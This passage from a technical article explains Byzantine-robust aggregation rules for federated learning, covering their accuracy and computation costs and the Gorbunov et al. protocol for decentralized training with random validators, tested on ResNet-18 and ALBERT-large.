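
Privacy protection is one obstacle. Seven of the 14 platforms offer secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. The server can compute an average from that sum, but it can't find a median or compare distances. It also can't check an update's length, so even norm-bounding needs additional cryptography. IBM's platform and Flower offer both robust rules and secure aggregation, but the two may not work together.

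Robust rules also reduce accuracy and increase computing time. The table gives the clean accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 workers, and how the server's computation grows with the number of parameters d and the number of updates n.

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Server's work grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | d · n |
| Norm-bounding | 86.6% | d · n |
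| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | d · n · log n |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | d · n² |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% | d · n · log n |
| Bulyan | 81.1% | d · n² |
| Krum | 46.9% | d · n² |

Krum loses 40 points with nobody attacking. It follows one worker per round, and here each worker has only about 50 images.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that rules such as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean require too much computation for production, where a server may draw up to 5,000 workers per round. How much they require depends on the model's size. Krum and its relatives would have to compare 12.5 million pairs of updates. With a million parameters, this takes about four seconds on a processor that does 10 trillion operations per second, and the updates fill 20 gigabytes of memory. With a billion parameters, it takes about an hour per round, and the updates fill 20 terabytes. The computation and memory are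 therefore manageable for a phone keyboard's small model but prohibitive for a large language model. The experiments used 50 updates per round, which make only 1,225 pairs.

### Training without a central server

All the rules so far rely on a server that everyone trusts. Volunteers or small companies that pool their computers may not have one. A single server is also a bottleneck, since it must receive a full update from every worker. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a protocol that divides the server's job among the workers.

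With n workers, each worker cuts its gradient into n pieces, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others. Worker 1 combines everyone's first piece with centered clipping, worker 2 combines the second pieces, and so on. Each worker then sends its result to all the others. Each worker transfers at most about two gradients' worth of data in each direction, however many workers there are.

Centered clipping limits the harm attackers can do in one step, and random inspections stop them from repeating it. Before sending its gradient, every worker publishes a hash of it, a short code that commits the worker to that exact vector. The workers then jointly generate a random number, which nobody can predict or control, to choose a validator and a target. The validator recomputes the target's gradient from the same training examples and accuses the target if the hash doesn't match. After an accusation,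 all workers repeat the calculation and ban whichever of the two was lying.

A worker could also cheat when it combines the pieces. If x is the correct result of centered clipping for the pieces g₁, …, gₙ, then

Σᵢ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0.

No single worker has all the terms needed to check that the sum is zero, so the workers draw a random direction z and each publishes the inner product of z with its own term. These n numbers must add up to zero. The worker that did the combining had to commit to x before anyone knew z, so it can't choose an error that the test would miss. The checks add about n² numbers to each worker's traffic. For 16 workers that is 256 numbers, which is negligible next to a gradient with millions of entries.

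Other protocols have several workers compute every gradient and compare the copies. Gorbunov and colleagues cite DETOX, from 2019, among the methods that increase network traffic several times. If three workers compute each gradient, two thirds of the computing goes into checking. With random inspection, a validator skips one step of its own work, so with one validator among 16 workers, checking uses a sixteenth of the computing power.

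Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Seven of the 16 workers were Byzantine, a larger share than in most tests. They behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked in every step until the other workers banned them, which usually took less than 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator, the model recovered its accuracy after every attack except ALIE, where recovery required two validators. Without an attack, the protocol lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points after 25,000 steps. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the original centered clipping, which were all run with a trusted server, failed under most of the attacks.

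That comparison favours the new protocol, because it can ban attackers and the other three methods can't. The main results come from the period after the last ban, so they measure recovery from attacks more than resistance to them. The protocol also works only if every worker has access to all the training data, since a validator must be able to recompute any worker's gradient. Volunteers training on public text can meet this requirement, but hospitals and phone users can't, because their data has to stay where it is.

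### Larger language models

For a more demanding test, Gorbunov and colleagues trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They again used 16 machines, seven of them Byzantine, with one validator. Without an attack, the protocol raised the training loss by at most 1.3%. Some attacks increased the loss sharply, but it fell back in much less time than a new model would have needed to reach the same level.

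This test left out ALIE and inner product manipulation. Both attacks use the average of the honest gradients, and the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication in every step to obtain it, which is hard to do efficiently on separate machines. Real attackers would face the same obstacle, but the test on the larger model therefore did not include the attack that had required two validators on CIFAR-10.

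ALBERT-large was small even in 2021. It has less than a fiftieth as many parameters as the Pythia-1B model in the test by Han and colleagues. Both tests measured only the model's loss.
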